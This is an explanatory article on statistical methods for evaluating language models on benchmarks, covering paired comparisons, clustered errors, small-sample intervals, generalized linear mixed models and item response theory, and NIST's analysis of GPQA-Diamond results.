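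Many public leaderboards use too few questions to reliably detect the gaps they display. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calls a gap "resolved" if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time. This requires a *z* of about 2.8, so an unresolved gap can still be statistically significant. By this standard, 11 of 40 pairs on an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard were unresolved, as were four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions.

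Kotawala also calculated that, for the 40 leaderboard pairs, an unpaired comparison would typically require 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. The paper attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is for paired comparisons.

### Items that come in groups

All of these formulas assume that the evaluator draws each item independently, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. For example, five questions about one passage provide less information than five about different passages.

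Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. If each group has *m* items and the correlation between scores in the same group is ρ, the variance is multiplied by

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose the 198 items were 66 passages with three questions each, and ρ were 0.5. The design effect would be 2, and the margin for generalized accuracy with ten trials would grow from 4.5 to 6.4 points. If ρ were 1, each passage would count as a single item. The margin for benchmark accuracy wouldn't change, because the evaluator isn't drawing new passages.

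In practice, evaluators calculate *clustered standard errors*, which estimate the correlation from the scores and work with groups of different sizes. Miller calculated them for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, it nearly doubled. On the reading test RACE-H, it rose by only a tenth.

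*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect directly. GSM-Symbolic is a mathematics benchmark with many versions of each problem, made by changing details such as the numbers in a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded how much one small model's score varied. When each problem came from a different template, the standard deviation was 2.7 points. With ten templates and ten versions of each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval had almost the same width in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

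Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of groups, because they estimate the differences between groups from the groups in the sample. Qiu tested a similar method, the *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole groups at random to see how much the score changes. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with tasks from two projects and never with tasks from one. When Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier data and widened the ordinary interval to match, the intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time.

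Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a group. When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as groups, the number of unresolved gaps rose from four to six out of nine. Grouping by subject is appropriate for a claim about new subjects, since a model may do unusually well or badly in any one of them. But for a claim about new questions in the same 14 subjects, the subjects are fixed. In Qiu's tests on MATH-500, ordinary intervals were much too narrow when each draw contained a random selection of subjects and difficulty levels, but they contained the true score 99% of the time when Qiu kept the mix constant.

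### Small benchmarks and scores near 100%

An interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average relies on the *central limit theorem*, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. The approximation is poor when there are few items or when nearly all the scores are the same.

The interval fails most clearly when a model gets a perfect score. If a model answers all 20 questions in a test correctly, the scores have no spread, the standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This implies that the model could never fail a similar question, which 20 correct answers can't establish. When the score is just below perfect, the interval extends past 100%. On a benchmark of 198 items with one trial each, this happens when the model gets one, two or three items wrong.

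Several older methods avoid both problems. The *Wilson interval* contains every accuracy that is statistically compatible with the observed score, using the standard error that each of those accuracies would imply. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact probabilities in place of the normal distribution. A Bayesian evaluator starts with a *prior*, a distribution of plausible accuracies before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally plausible at the start, the updated distribution is a beta distribution, and the range that contains its middle 95% serves as the interval. For perfect scores, the methods give:

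| Score | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.2% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |
| 198 of 198 | 100% to 100% | 98.1% to 100% | 98.2% to 100% | 98.2% to 99.99% |

The choice of interval matters much less when accuracy is not close to 0% or 100%. For a model with 158 right answers out of 198, the normal interval runs from 74.2% to 85.4% and the Wilson interval from 73.7% to 84.8%.

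Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should stop using normal intervals for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models with true accuracies chosen at random, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The normal method's 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every test size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The normal method's shortfall at 100 questions is modest, so for a benchmark the size of GPQA-Diamond the argument is strongest when scores are near 100%, as those of the leading models now are.

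Bowyer and colleagues found larger problems in more complicated cases. When questions came in groups, clustered standard errors also produced intervals that were too narrow for small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage. They also recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons. Bayesian results depend on the prior, but in their tests the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than normal ones, even when the prior matched the models poorly.

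In the later paper *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) supports the warning about normal intervals but disputes part of the advice. Arawjo simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single model's right-or-wrong scores. For paired comparisons, Arawjo found that Bonett and Price's interval was more reliable in the worst cases than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method, and much faster. The Bayesian method also got worse above about 125 items. Both papers advise against the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples individual items, for small tests. In Arawjo's simulations of paired right-or-wrong scores, no version of it reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items.

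These replacements mostly assume one trial per item. An evaluator with ten trials of each of 20 items can't enter 200 results into the Wilson formula to estimate generalized accuracy, because trials of the same item aren't independent. Arawjo's software includes versions of the Wilson and Bonett–Price intervals for repeated trials, but Arawjo leaves validating them to future work.

For very small tests, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes Bayesian models that share information between related groups of tasks, so that the estimate for a group with fewer than 20 results can also use results from the others. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

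## How a generalized linear mixed model estimates accuracy

An evaluator who fits a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM) analyses the answers of all the tested language models together. The evaluator estimates how capable each model is and how much the items vary in difficulty, then calculates accuracy from these estimates. Averaging uses only the scores of the model, or pair of models, under study. The GLMM's intervals for generalized accuracy can be narrower than those from averaging, but they depend on more assumptions.

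### The equation

NIST's summary pages do not give the report's exact specification, so the equation here is the standard form for right-or-wrong answers. *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function* (De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues, 2011) explains GLMMs in three steps, which the equation follows. First, the model's capability and the item's easiness add up to a single number. A formula then converts that number into a probability of success. Finally, the model answers correctly with that probability, as if by the toss of a weighted coin.

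The number in the first step is the *log-odds* of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.4. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 20% chance has log-odds of about −1.4. Any number is a valid log-odds value, so adding capability to easiness never produces a chance above 100% or below zero.

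For language model *j* and item *i*, the equation is

log(*p*ᵢⱼ ÷ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = θⱼ + *b*ᵢ, where *b*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The model effect θⱼ is a *fixed effect*, a separate number for each language model. The item effect *b*ᵢ is a *random effect*, which the GLMM treats as a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the item spread. *b*ᵢ is positive for easy items and negative for hard ones. The GLMM is called "mixed" because it combines fixed and random effects, and "generalized" because it uses log-odds instead of the score itself.

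Evaluators usually care about particular language models but want to generalize beyond particular items, so the models get fixed effects and the items get random effects. The choice between fixed and random effects determines what a result applies to. In *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), several models answered the same yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. The analysis used fixed effects for the models and questions and a random effect for the papers, so its conclusions extend to other papers but not to other questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025) tested five models on 21,955 species and used a random effect for species.

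The GLMM is fitted to a table with one row per trial, which records the model, the item and whether the answer was right. Ten trials by each of 22 models on 198 items would make 43,560 rows. In the notation of lme4, a common R package, the GLMM is `correct ~ 0 + model + (1 | item)`. Fitting it produces 22 model effects, one estimate of how much the items vary in easiness, and a predicted easiness for each item.

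### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Software fits the GLMM by searching for the model effects and item spread that make the observed answers most probable. An item's easiness can't be observed directly, so the calculation has to account for every value it might have.

Suppose three models have effects of 0, 1 and 2, the item spread is 2, and only the strongest model solved an item. The table gives the chance of that result for three possible values of the item's easiness. The weight is how common each value is under the normal distribution, relative to an easiness of zero.

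| Easiness *b* | Chance of these answers | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.322 | 0.61 | 0.195 |
| 0 | 0.118 | 1.00 | 0.118 |
| +2 | 0.006 | 0.61 | 0.003 |

The answers point to a hard item. The software adds up such products over the whole range of *b*, which gives the item's *marginal likelihood*:

likelihood of item *i* = ∫ P(answers to item *i* | *b*) × *f*(*b*) d*b*

Here *f*(*b*) is the normal density with spread σ. Multiplying the likelihoods of all the items gives the quantity that the software maximizes.

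The integral has no exact formula, so programs use different approximations. The *Laplace method* replaces the logarithm of the curve under the integral with a parabola at its peak, while *quadrature* adds up the curve's height at a few well-chosen points. The choice often makes little difference. De Boeck (2008), in *Random Item IRT Models*, used four programs to fit a similar regression to 316 students' answers to 24 questions, and the estimates of the variance between questions ranged only from 1.276 to 1.289.

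An evaluator could instead give each item its own fixed effect, but the number of unknowns would then grow with the size of the benchmark. *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, an online teaching module, describes the corresponding problem in educational testing, where estimating a separate ability for every student biases the estimates for the questions. The estimated difficulty of an item that no model solved would also be infinite. With a random effect, the normal distribution pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. In the three-model example, the most probable easiness is about −1.3, but it would be −1.8 if the evaluator ignored the distribution.

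### Fitting by Bayesian sampling

A Bayesian evaluator adds prior distributions for the model effects and the item spread. Software then draws thousands of sets of values for all the effects and the spread, in proportion to how plausible each set is given the priors and the data. The evaluator calculates the accuracy implied by each set and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Bayesian estimation takes more computing and checking than maximum likelihood. Analysts usually run several chains of draws from different starting points and check that they settle on the same distribution. A statistic called R̂ compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and should be close to 1.

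*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of explanations written by language models, fitted GLMMs to right-or-wrong judgments by maximum likelihood, then refitted them by Bayesian sampling wherever the first analysis found no effect on accuracy. The Bayesian fit gives a range of plausible effect sizes, which is useful because a non-significant result alone cannot distinguish a small effect from an uncertain one. The prior for the fixed effects was normal with a standard deviation of 1.5, which allows large effects but makes extreme ones unlikely.

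### From log-odds back to accuracy

Suppose a model has an effect of 2 and the item spread is also 2. An item of average difficulty has *b* = 0, so the log-odds of success are 2 and the chance is

1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88

It is easy to mistake this 88% for the model's accuracy. Generalized accuracy is the average chance over all items, and that is only about 78%:

generalized accuracy = ∫ *f*(*b*) ÷ (1 + e^−(θ + *b*)) d*b* ≈ 0.78

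The gap arises because the chance of success cannot rise far above 88% but can fall a long way below it:

| Item | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Two spreads easier than average | 6 | 99.8% |
| One spread easier | 4 | 98.2% |
| Average | 2 | 88.1% |
| One spread harder | 0 | 50.0% |
| Two spreads harder | −2 | 11.9% |

An item one spread easier than average adds 10 points to the chance, while an item one spread harder removes 38.

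The size of the gap depends on the item spread. With a spread of 3, the same model effect gives an accuracy of about 72%. Evaluators therefore cannot compare model effects between benchmarks without accounting for the spreads.

Analysts in medicine face the same problem when they turn a patient-level regression into a rate for a whole population. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* suggests integrating numerically over the random effect, and *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016) introduces a fast method for this integral. An evaluator can also draw 100,000 values of *b* from the fitted distribution, convert each to a probability and average the results. A common approximation divides the model effect by √(1 + 0.35σ²) before converting it. In the example, this gives 78.4%, compared with the more exact 77.5%.

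The evaluator must convert the confidence interval in the same way. Converting the two ends of the interval for θ directly gives an interval around 88%, for an average item. An interval for accuracy must also allow for uncertainty in the item spread. To include it, the evaluator can use a standard formula (the *delta method*) or recalculate accuracy for many plausible pairs of θ and σ.

Evaluators can estimate benchmark accuracy from the same fit. They average the chances of a correct answer on the benchmark's own questions, using each question's predicted easiness instead of the whole distribution of easiness. The fit also gives the two variances that determine the error of an average. In the example, the between-question variance *B* is 0.062 and the within-question variance *W* is 0.112.

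### Where the extra precision comes from

With one trial per item, an evaluator can't separate *B* from *W* for a single language model. McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011), in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, make the same point about any data with one observation per group. Only strong assumptions can then separate differences between groups from chance. But if 22 models each attempt an item once, the evaluator has 22 observations of it. If items that are hard for one model are also hard for the others, the evaluator can use these observations to estimate the item spread without repeated trials.

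Assuming that item difficulty follows a normal distribution also makes the estimate more precise. Averaging estimates accuracy from the benchmark's items alone, so an unusual number of very hard items in the sample moves the estimate directly. A GLMM uses the items to estimate the centre and spread of that distribution, which determines how common very hard items should be.

A GLMM may narrow the interval only slightly. In the example where the model effect and the spread are both 2, suppose the evaluator has 198 items and runs so many trials that randomness in the answers no longer matters. Averaging would give an interval of plus or minus 3.5 points, and a correct GLMM would give plus or minus 3.4, by the usual large-sample formula for maximum likelihood. The benefit is larger when items differ greatly, as they do if a model nearly always or nearly never solves most of them. If the spread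 were 5 and the model effect 4.3, accuracy would be 79% and the margin would fall by about 8%, from 4.7 to 4.3 points.

A GLMM helps more when the models have not attempted the same items. Suppose a new model has attempted only the 100 items that other models find hardest, because a full run was too expensive. Its average score would be misleadingly low. The GLMM can correct for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how hard those 100 items are.

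NIST reports that GLMMs, "when well specified", give more precise estimates on both simulated and real benchmark data. If the normal distribution the model assumes is a poor fit, the resulting interval can be narrow and in the wrong place.

### The link to item response theory

Educational testers have used nearly the same equation for decades. *Item response theory* (IRT) estimates students' abilities and questions' difficulties together, and its simplest version is the *one-parameter logistic* (1PL) or Rasch form:

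log(*p*ᵢⱼ ÷ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = θⱼ − βᵢ

Here θⱼ is the ability of student *j*, and βᵢ is the difficulty of question *i*, the only parameter each question has. Replacing βᵢ with −*b*ᵢ gives the GLMM equation, except for a constant that sets the zero point of the scale.

Testers normally treat students as a random sample and questions as fixed, which suits calibrating a bank of questions for future students. De Boeck argues that testers who want to measure individuals should do the reverse, because they want conclusions that hold for other questions. His model treats students as fixed and questions as random, with normally distributed difficulties. Replacing the students with language models gives the standard GLMM for a benchmark.

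De Boeck gives two reasons for treating items as random. The items may come from a larger population, or the distribution of item difficulty may express uncertainty before anyone has seen the data. The second reason avoids the dispute over imaginary populations, but it justifies only the fitting method. A claim about generalized accuracy still requires a population of items.

In the 1PL form, a given difference between two models' effects corresponds to the same ratio between their odds of success on every item. If one model's effect is 0.7 higher, its odds are about twice the other's, so its chance of success is 67% on an item where the other has 50%, and 95% where the other has 90%. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, if the 1PL form is correct, a test-taker's total score contains all the information about ability that the answers provide. A GLMM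 of this kind therefore ranks models in the same order as their average scores when every model attempts each item equally often. CAISI also uses the 1PL form in its comparisons of American and Chinese models.

The more elaborate two-parameter IRT model multiplies ability by a separate slope for each item, so some items distinguish strong AI models from weak ones more sharply than others. De Boeck and colleagues explain that this product of two unknowns puts the model outside the GLMM class, and standard GLMM software can't fit it.

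### Normally distributed difficulties

Easiness may not follow a normal distribution. A benchmark could combine a large group of routine questions with a small group of nearly impossible ones, or its creators could have removed every question that was too easy.

McCulloch and Neuhaus reviewed what happens when the assumed shape of the distribution is wrong, and found that the effect depends on the quantity being estimated. In benchmark terms, each item is a cluster of answers from different language models. Comparisons within clusters are barely affected, so the estimated difference between two language models' effects is fairly reliable. The estimated overall level is more sensitive to the wrong assumption. They cite earlier work that found bias of 20% or more in a regression's intercept when the analyst assumed a normal distribution but the true one was skewed. They warn that such bias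 can carry over to the estimated mean outcome, which for a benchmark is accuracy.

Their own simulation was less alarming. They generated data for 200 clusters from a very skewed distribution and fitted a GLMM that assumed a normal one. The bias in the intercept stayed below 10%, and the estimated within-cluster effect was almost unbiased. They also analysed the blood pressure of 1,378 women over four visits, assuming four different distribution shapes. The estimated trend ranged only from 0.84 to 0.87 in log-odds per visit, while the intercept ranged from −4.28 to −3.96.

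Plotting the predicted easiness of the items is an unreliable check on the GLMM, because the predictions tend to take on the shape that the analyst assumed for the distribution. A better check is to compare the GLMM's accuracy estimate with the simple average, which does not depend on that assumption. If every model attempted every item, a clear gap between the two suggests a fault in the GLMM. The evaluator can also simulate answers from the fitted GLMM and compare the number of items that every model gets wrong with the number in the real data.

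One remedy is to fit a more flexible distribution, such as a mixture of two normal curves. Another is to add known features of the items, such as their subject, as fixed effects, so that only the remaining differences between items have to be normal. When De Boeck did this with the students' questions, the variance between questions fell from 1.28 to 0.16. An evaluator who is still unsure of the distribution's shape can report accuracy calculated by averaging and use the GLMM only to compare model effects.

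Estimates for individual items are more sensitive to the assumed distribution of the random effects. Vu (2024), in *Random Effects Misspecification and its Consequences for Prediction*, studied data from a mixture of normal distributions and found that assuming a single normal distribution almost always increased the average error in predicting the random effects, most of all in small clusters. McCulloch and Neuhaus found the opposite pattern with their skewed distribution. The error rose by about 5% in clusters of two and by about 20% in the larger ones. Neither result establishes how many answers per item evaluators need to keep this error small.

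### One order of difficulty for all models

The basic equation gives each item a single easiness, so if item 12 is harder than item 13 for one model, it must be harder for all of them. Real models have different strengths, so which item is harder can vary from model to model.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, half on mathematics and half on coding. Model A always solves the mathematics items and never the coding items, and model B does the reverse. With ten trials per model on each item, every item receives ten right answers and ten wrong ones. A GLMM with one easiness value per item would estimate that all items are equally easy and that each model has a 50% chance of solving any of them. Its standard error for either model's accuracy would be √(0.25 ÷ 2,000), or 1.1 percentage points. The correct standard error for new items is √(0.25 ÷ 200), or 3.5 points, because a model's ten trials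 on an item always agree.

This example is extreme, but the intervals are also too narrow in milder cases, because a GLMM that ignores a model's particular strengths treats that model's consistent results on an item as independent evidence.

Repeated trials make the assumption testable. A tester can't measure a student's chance of success on a question by asking it repeatedly, because the student will remember it. But as Stanford AIMS Lab notes, an evaluator can ask a language model the same question many times in separate sessions and estimate each *p*ᵢⱼ from the results. The single order holds if the models' log-odds differ by the same amount on every item, apart from variation that chance would explain.

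The direct remedy is a *model-by-item effect*, a second random effect for each combination of model and item:

log(*p*ᵢⱼ ÷ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = θⱼ + *b*ᵢ + *c*ᵢⱼ, where *c*ᵢⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

The evaluator needs at least two trials per item to distinguish *c*ᵢⱼ from random variation in the answers. The evaluator calculates generalized accuracy by averaging over both distributions, which have a combined spread of √(σ² + τ²).

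Sometimes the pattern follows known groups of items or models. If some models do relatively better or worse on certain subjects, the evaluator can give each model a separate effect for each subject. If different items are hard for models from two developers, De Boeck's *random item profile* model is a closer fit. It gives each item two difficulties, one for each group of test-takers, and estimates the correlation between them.

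A faulty question can also break the order. If strong models fail a question that weak ones solve, the official answer may be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a 2025 study by Truong and colleagues, who used such patterns to search nine benchmarks for bad questions. In the best case, human experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions. Evaluators should still read a question before deleting it, because it may test a real skill that the other questions don't.

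### Independent trials

The GLMM also assumes that trial results are independent given the model and item effects. Questions about the same passage or a fault that affects a whole run can violate this assumption.

Evaluators can test the assumption by subtracting the predicted chance of a correct answer from each score and checking whether the differences are correlated. If a model's differences on two items tend to rise and fall together, the items probably share something the GLMM doesn't account for.

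The evaluator can correct for this by adding another random effect, which has to match the cause. If a passage is hard for every model, the GLMM needs an effect for each passage. If a passage is hard for only one model, it needs an effect for each combination of model and passage. If a run is faulty, it needs an effect for each run. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt a random effect because the same prompts recur under several conditions, such as with and without web search.

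If a company's server stores an answer and returns it whenever the same question arrives, ten trials of that question give no more information than one, and a random effect cannot correct for this. The evaluator can check for this by looking for identical long answers, and can turn off the storage.

### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

In the basic equation, the chance of success approaches zero as items get harder. But random guessing succeeds 25% of the time on four-option questions and 50% of the time in "Formal Fallacies", where the only answers are "valid" and "invalid".

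Lucky guesses make hard items look easier than they are, so the GLMM underestimates how much items vary in difficulty. The evaluator can check for this by looking at the weakest models' results on the hardest items. Success rates that level off near 25% suggest guessing. Rates can also fall below 25%, because question writers often include a wrong answer that looks right.

The remedy is a minimum chance, or *guessing parameter*:

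*p*ᵢⱼ = 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ (1 + e^−(θⱼ + *b*ᵢ))

If the log-odds are −3, the basic equation gives a 5% chance of success and this one gives 29%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also sets the minimum at one divided by the number of options, and connects it to the *three-parameter* IRT model, which has a difficulty, a slope and a guessing parameter for each item. With a fixed minimum and no slopes, the regression is still a GLMM, but with an unusual conversion formula. Estimating a separate minimum for each item requires IRT software. It also requires much more data, because the minimum can be estimated only from answers to very hard questions.

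### HiBayES

HiBayES, short for hierarchical Bayesian modelling for AI evaluation statistics, is the Bayesian framework from Luettgau and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, released it nine months before the NIST report. The release included a Python package that reads logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation software.

"Hierarchical" means the random effects are nested. Trials belong to items, items to benchmarks, and benchmarks to broader domains such as coding or reasoning. Each benchmark's effect comes from a distribution for its domain, so results on one benchmark also inform the estimates for related benchmarks. Luettgau and colleagues fit these regressions by Bayesian sampling. By default, they run four chains, discard the first 2,000 draws of each, and keep the next 2,000 to 4,000.

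In the first of three applications that Luettgau and colleagues present, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. HiBayES estimated the model's accuracy at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (95% interval 83% to 85%). Luettgau and colleagues describe the ordinary standard errors as much narrower and therefore misleading, but they compare a single standard error with a 95% interval. An ordinary 95% interval for the coding score runs from about 44% to 50%, almost the same as the HiBayES interval.

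The two methods differed on the model's overall accuracy. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, because most of the items test reasoning. The HiBayES estimate is roughly two thirds, halfway between the two domain scores, because the regression weights the domains equally. The methods estimate different quantities, and an evaluator could get a figure similar to the HiBayES estimate by averaging the two domain scores.

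The second application compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks and found much the same differences as ordinary tests did. The regression contained no item effects, so it did not account for both models having answered the same questions.

The third concerns small samples, and Luettgau and colleagues consider handling them the framework's main strength. Running an AI agent on one task can cost hundreds of dollars, so evaluators may have fewer than 20 results per evaluation. Luettgau's team tested four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, with ten attempts per task, and ran two of the models at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, the models passed all ten attempts or failed all ten.

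To handle this, they replaced the usual binomial regression with a *beta-binomial* one. It gives each combination of model, task and reasoning effort its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution, which can concentrate near 0 and 1. The beta-binomial regression scored better on WAIC, which estimates how well a regression will predict new data.

Luettgau and colleagues attribute the improvement to the two peaks in the success rates. That may be only part of the reason, since normally distributed item effects can also produce two peaks. For example, with a model effect of 0 and an item spread of 5, more than half the items would have a chance of success below 5% or above 95%. The beta-binomial version also lets models differ in which tasks they find hard, much as a model-by-item effect does, which probably explains some of its advantage.

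The GAIA test provides limited evidence about small samples because, although it had only ten attempts per task, it had 11,650 in total. Luettgau and colleagues also used real models, whose true accuracy is unknown, so they could not count how often their intervals contained it. Bowyer and colleagues did count this in their simulations of small tests, and their results give better support for using Bayesian methods on such tests.

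In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule can mislead evaluators because it would count a model with an interval from 40% to 90% after a handful of tasks as equivalent to a thoroughly tested model with an interval from 60% to 65%. The first model could be 25 points better or 20 points worse. A safer test is to set in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, and to call the models equivalent only if the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit.

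## What NIST found in simulations and with 22 language models

Keller and colleagues tested GLMMs on simulated benchmark data and on 22 frontier models' answers to GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They report that the GLMMs estimated generalized accuracy correctly and with less uncertainty than averaging. They also used the GLMMs to study the benchmarks, including which questions were hard for the models and how consistently the models answered each one.

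### What a simulation can check

In a simulation, such as those by Bowyer and colleagues, the researcher sets the true accuracy and can therefore check whether the intervals contain it. Suppose the true accuracy is 78%. A computer draws 198 item difficulties, generates a model's answers and calculates an interval by each method. After 1,000 repetitions, the researcher counts how many of each method's intervals contain 78%. A valid 95% method should produce about 950, though chance alone could easily move the count anywhere between 936 and 964. If a method produces only 800, its intervals are too narrow.

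With real data, a researcher can check only whether the methods agree and how wide their intervals are. But real benchmarks have item difficulties that no formula generated, while a simulation covers only the conditions its designers chose. A GLMM will do well on data generated from the same GLMM. Skewed item difficulties, which McCulloch and Neuhaus simulated, or language models with different strengths would be a harder test. NIST's condition, "when well specified", applies to its results on both simulated and real data.

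### Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond

NIST published a comparison of the methods for some of the 22 models. The methods gave similar accuracy estimates for each model but different intervals.

For benchmark accuracy, the simple average method gave much wider intervals than a valid regression-free method. For generalized accuracy, the simple average method gave the widest intervals, followed by the regression-free method, which used repeated trials. The GLMM gave the narrowest intervals.

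Even a modest gain in precision is valuable when questions are expensive to write. Narrowing an interval by 10% would otherwise take 23% more questions, or about 46 more graduate-level questions for GPQA-Diamond.

The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, so some pairs of models may differ significantly on the 198 questions but not on similar ones. In a separate experiment, *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions and 871 rewritten variants, with five trials per question. The average score was almost the same on the originals (79.27%) and the variants (79.42%). Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1 stayed first and second, but Kimi K2 Thinking gained 3.5 points and rose from eighth to third. Rankings could probably change more on a fresh set of questions, because the variants are closer to the originals than independently written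 questions would be.

### Whether the GLMM's intervals should be narrower

The accuracy estimates agree, which suggests that the GLMM's assumed distribution of difficulty was not badly wrong. Their agreement is only weak evidence that the intervals have the right width, because the width also depends on the assumption that questions rank in the same order of difficulty for every model.

That assumption fails for many models on BIG-Bench Hard, one of NIST's three benchmarks. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 of its items. They extended the 1PL form by giving every model and item a position on a two-dimensional map:

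log-odds of success = model effect + item easiness − distance between model and item

A model therefore does better than its overall level on items near it and worse on distant ones. The raw scores show why the extra term is needed. Two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, solved 109 and 113 of the 250 items in "Ruin Names", a task about humorous misspellings. But the first did about 30 points better on items where the right answer was option A, and the second did about 35 points better where it was C.

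Some of these differences come from answering habits rather than from knowledge. In "Navigation", where every answer is "Yes" or "No", the 145 "No" items and the 105 "Yes" items formed two separate groups on the map. Luo and colleagues estimated how much these habits contributed to each model's score. Removing that contribution moved the ranks of two models, whose totals differed by only 14 right answers, by hundreds of places in opposite directions.

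The models came from a public leaderboard of open models, and the 22 frontier models in NIST's test may show weaker effects of this kind. The result is still a good reason to include a model-by-item effect before trusting a GLMM's narrower interval. NIST notes that GLMMs offer some ways to check their assumptions, which can also reveal problems with a benchmark's design.

### Which questions the models found hard

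A fitted GLMM estimates the difficulty of each item. NIST found that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), an earlier study, found a similar weakness in models that reason step by step. The models gained a lot from reasoning in physics but lagged in chemistry and biology. The paper suggests that this is because many physics problems break down into simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology depend more on specialist knowledge or field-specific steps, such as breaking down a reaction. The models also wrote more on chemistry problems than on others.

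Chemistry strongly affects the overall score because it supplies 93 of the 198 questions, compared with 86 for physics and 19 for biology. Changing the subjects' proportions would change most models' accuracy, even if the questions were the same. The two studies differ on biology, but 19 questions are too few to show which is right. If a model scored 80% on them, the usual 95% interval for its accuracy on similar biology questions would be plus or minus 18 points.

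NIST also compared the estimated difficulties with the labels that the question writers had assigned, which were "undergrad – hard", "grad – hard" and "expert". The median difficulty in all three groups was close to zero, the average for the benchmark, so the expert questions were not typically harder for the language models than the others. The groups differed mainly in spread, which was widest for the undergraduate questions and narrowest for the expert ones.

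NIST offers two explanations, which could both be true. Humans and language models may find different questions difficult, or the writers may have misjudged how difficult the questions are even for humans.

The best comparison is in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). The paper fitted the 1PL form to the results of thousands of models, separately for each benchmark, and compared the estimated difficulties with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weaker than 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The stronger correlations were not consistent across benchmarks. For example, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with estimated difficulty on the GSM8K mathematics problems, but −0.08 on the harder MATH problems.

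Careless labelling by GPQA's writers is unlikely to fully explain the weak relationship, because it recurs across benchmarks that different people labelled on different scales. But individual labels do look wrong. One GPQA question labelled "post graduate" was among the easiest tenth for models. It asks for a distinctive feature of High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering, a way of coating surfaces. Only one option mentions "short, intense plasma pulses", so a reader could choose it by matching "pulses" to "impulse" without knowing any physics.

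The filter used to create GPQA-Diamond could also weaken the relationship, because it removed much of the variation in human difficulty and so left less for even accurate labels to predict. The filter can't fully explain the mismatch either, because Kordi and colleagues found similar mismatches in a larger version of GPQA and in unrelated benchmarks.

To decide between the explanations, researchers would need many people's answers to the same questions. If human success rates matched the labels but not the models' results, different questions would be hard for humans and for models. If human success rates didn't match the labels, the writers would have misjudged how hard the questions were.

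### Extreme difficulty as a sign of a faulty question

NIST suggests using difficulty estimates to find questions that may be flawed. If the answer key is wrong, capable models will be marked wrong for choosing the correct option, so the question will look extremely hard.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) gives an example from a Thai exam. A question asked how many nouns a passage contained. The answer was seven, but the software that converted the printed exam to text had probably misread the Thai numeral 7 as a 3. That left no correct option, so even a model that counted the nouns correctly could only guess.

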